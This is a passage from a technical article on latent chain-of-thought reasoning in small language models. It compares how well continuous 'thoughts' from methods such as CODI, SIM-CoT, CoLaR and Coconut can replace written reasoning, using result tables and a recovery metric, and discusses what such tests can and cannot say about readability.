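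| Method and model | R, own thoughts | R, another question's thoughts | R, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 89.0% | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| SIM-CoT, Llama-3.2-1B | 92.2% | 45.8% | 74.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 83.8% | 55.5% | 16.3% |
| SIM-CoT, GPT-2 | 76.5% | 38.6% | 10.1% |
| CoLaR, Llama-3.2-1B | 2.1% | −104% | 4.7% |

Seddik and Fard count a method as passing if its score is closer to 100% than to the score of random vectors. CODI and SIM-CoT pass on both models, and CoLaR fails. Training matters, since the best of the three training-free methods scored 14.2% with Llama-3.2-1B on the same dataset, although the scored tokens differ.

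But the headline figures shrink considerably when compared with the controls. On Llama, vectors containing nothing about the problem recover 64% and 74%, probably because a model that has always had six filled slots behaves strangely when they are empty. Measured from the better of the two controls, the right thoughts cover between 62% and 70% of the remaining distance in all four CODI and SIM-CoT cases. That is still a large contribution, but SIM-CoT's lead over CODI on Llama almost disappears.

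With CoLaR, a question's own latent thoughts do about as well as an empty space, but thoughts from another question do far worse. The thoughts evidently carry some information about their question that affects the output, but they don't reproduce the effect of the written reasoning.

Seddik and Fard define three further properties. Minimality requires a thought to keep the information in the question that is needed for the output and discard the rest, and none of the six methods achieved it. Separability requires questions with different outputs to have distinguishable thoughts, and all three trained methods achieved it. Stability requires that a thought not depend on how the question is worded, but still show when the question could lead to several answers. The trained methods met the second requirement, and the audit had no measure for the first. The training-free methods failed on every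 property.

The high values of $R$ also depend on the question being in the prompt. Without it, the latent thoughts from CODI on Llama give only 4.3% of the help that the output text would give, though that score isn't strictly comparable with $R$.

### When written reasoning beats the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained multi-mode models to answer directly, in written steps or with latent thoughts. They weighted the three modes equally in the training loss and kept the version with the highest harmonic mean of the three validation accuracies, which penalises a model that is weak in any one mode. These models allow a related comparison of what the same weights can do with written steps and with latent thoughts. The two are separate attempts at a problem, so neither replaces the other within a run.

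| Multi-mode model | GSM8k-Aug, written | GSM8k-Aug, thoughts | ProsQA, written | ProsQA, thoughts | ProsQA, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 41.3% | 22.1% | 88.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 37.2% | 33.7% | 72.6% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 59.4% | 30.1% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 53.6% | 33.7% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 96.8% |

On arithmetic, latent thoughts score 3.5 to 29.3 points lower than written reasoning, and the gap depends on the training run. In the earlier version of the CODI and Llama experiment, whose figures Dilgren and Wiegreffe quote, written reasoning scored 42.1% and latent thoughts 41.6%. On ProsQA, latent thoughts and direct answers score about the same, and written reasoning scores lower than both.

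This creates a problem for anyone who puts text in place of thoughts. Take the Coconut model on Llama, and suppose that a decoder turns its thoughts into solutions as good as the ones the model writes for itself. Accuracy would rise from 30.1% to 59.4%. With the direct-answer score of 29.2% as the floor, the recovered share would be

$$\frac{59.4-29.2}{30.1-29.2} \approx 34.$$

The text would seem to restore 34 times what the thoughts contributed, but nearly all of that would be reasoning that the decoder added. The negative gaps for soft tokens could come from giving the model a more familiar input, but here the text would have supplied a better solution.

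A share of 34 is absurd, but smaller amounts of added reasoning are harder to spot. A decoder that lost half of what the thoughts held and compensated with its own arithmetic could produce a share of exactly 1. Checking for shared wrong answers would help expose this. In the Coconut example, at least 386 of the 1,319 test problems would change from wrong to right.

Decoded text can also lower accuracy by adding errors. The GPT-2 Coconut model scores 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without its latent thoughts, so losing information from them wouldn't lower its accuracy. But if the decoded text were no better than the model's own written steps, the score could still fall to 88.2%. An experimenter might mistakenly attribute that 6-point drop to information in the vectors that the readout missed.

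### Why the directions are not interchangeable

For one text, one set of thoughts and one continuation, the causality condition is an equation, so if it holds, either side could replace the other. The two kinds of test give different results because the reverse test uses what the model does after its ordinary written reasoning as the standard, while a substitution test uses what the model does after its latent thoughts and has to get the text from those thoughts.

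Carmen's puzzle problem (10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70) shows how the results can differ. Suppose a thought replaces the written step 10×3=30, and the vector holds both the 30 and the 40. The model can then write the other two equations, just as it would after the written step, so $R$ is close to 1.

Suppose the model has the same thought in a latent run, where it must answer at once. The thought contains both 30 and 40, so the model only has to add them. If the experimenter replaces the thought with "10×3=30", the model has to multiply 5 by 8 and do the addition before its next word, and a small model may fail. Because the text leaves out the 40, it may not be able to replace the thought, even though the thought could replace the text.

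It is unclear how often real thoughts hold extra content like this. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* presents evidence that neither Soft Thinking nor Coconut reasons by holding several paths in one vector. But the extra content doesn't have to be a competing path. In Carmen's problem it is a second result, which a readout of only the top token could miss.

The reverse test also doesn't measure whether anyone can read the thought. Seddik and Fard deliberately leave interpretability out of their definition because they regard it as a property of the observer, and they accept that the best possible thoughts might be opaque to people. For example, a model could shuffle the 768 numbers of every thought into a fixed new order and restore the original order before using them. $R$ would stay exactly the same because the model would lose no information, but vocabulary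 projection of the shuffled vectors would return unrelated words.

Latent vectors can be trained directly for the reverse test, but this leaves the question of whether they are readable just as open. *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a language model frozen and trains a small encoder to produce four blocks of four vectors each. The loss uses the same kind of KL divergence as Seddik and Fard's score to compare the model's predictions for the rest of a worked solution after $i$ written steps with its predictions after $i$ blocks. Since the model is frozen, training can't reduce the loss by adapting it to the vectors. *INTACT* also adjusts the position numbers so that the rest of the solution sits at the same positions in both runs, which removes a difference that a plain swap would introduce.

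That loss doesn't reward a block for resembling the words it replaces, so a block can serve the same function as "10×3=30" without any resemblance that a readout would detect. With these vectors after the question, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 75.8% to 79.3% on GSM8K. This gain doesn't measure how well the vectors replace text, because the model still writes out reasoning after them and a second stage of training rewards the encoder for correct answers.

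So the original test, which replaces the thoughts with decoded text, is the one that helps show whether a reader of the text sees the computation. The reverse test helps show whether a developer can save written tokens without changing what the model does next. A low $R$ is still a reason to doubt a readout. If a decoder writes a complete solution from thoughts that can't replace such a solution, as CoLaR's apparently can't, much of that solution probably came from the decoder or the question.
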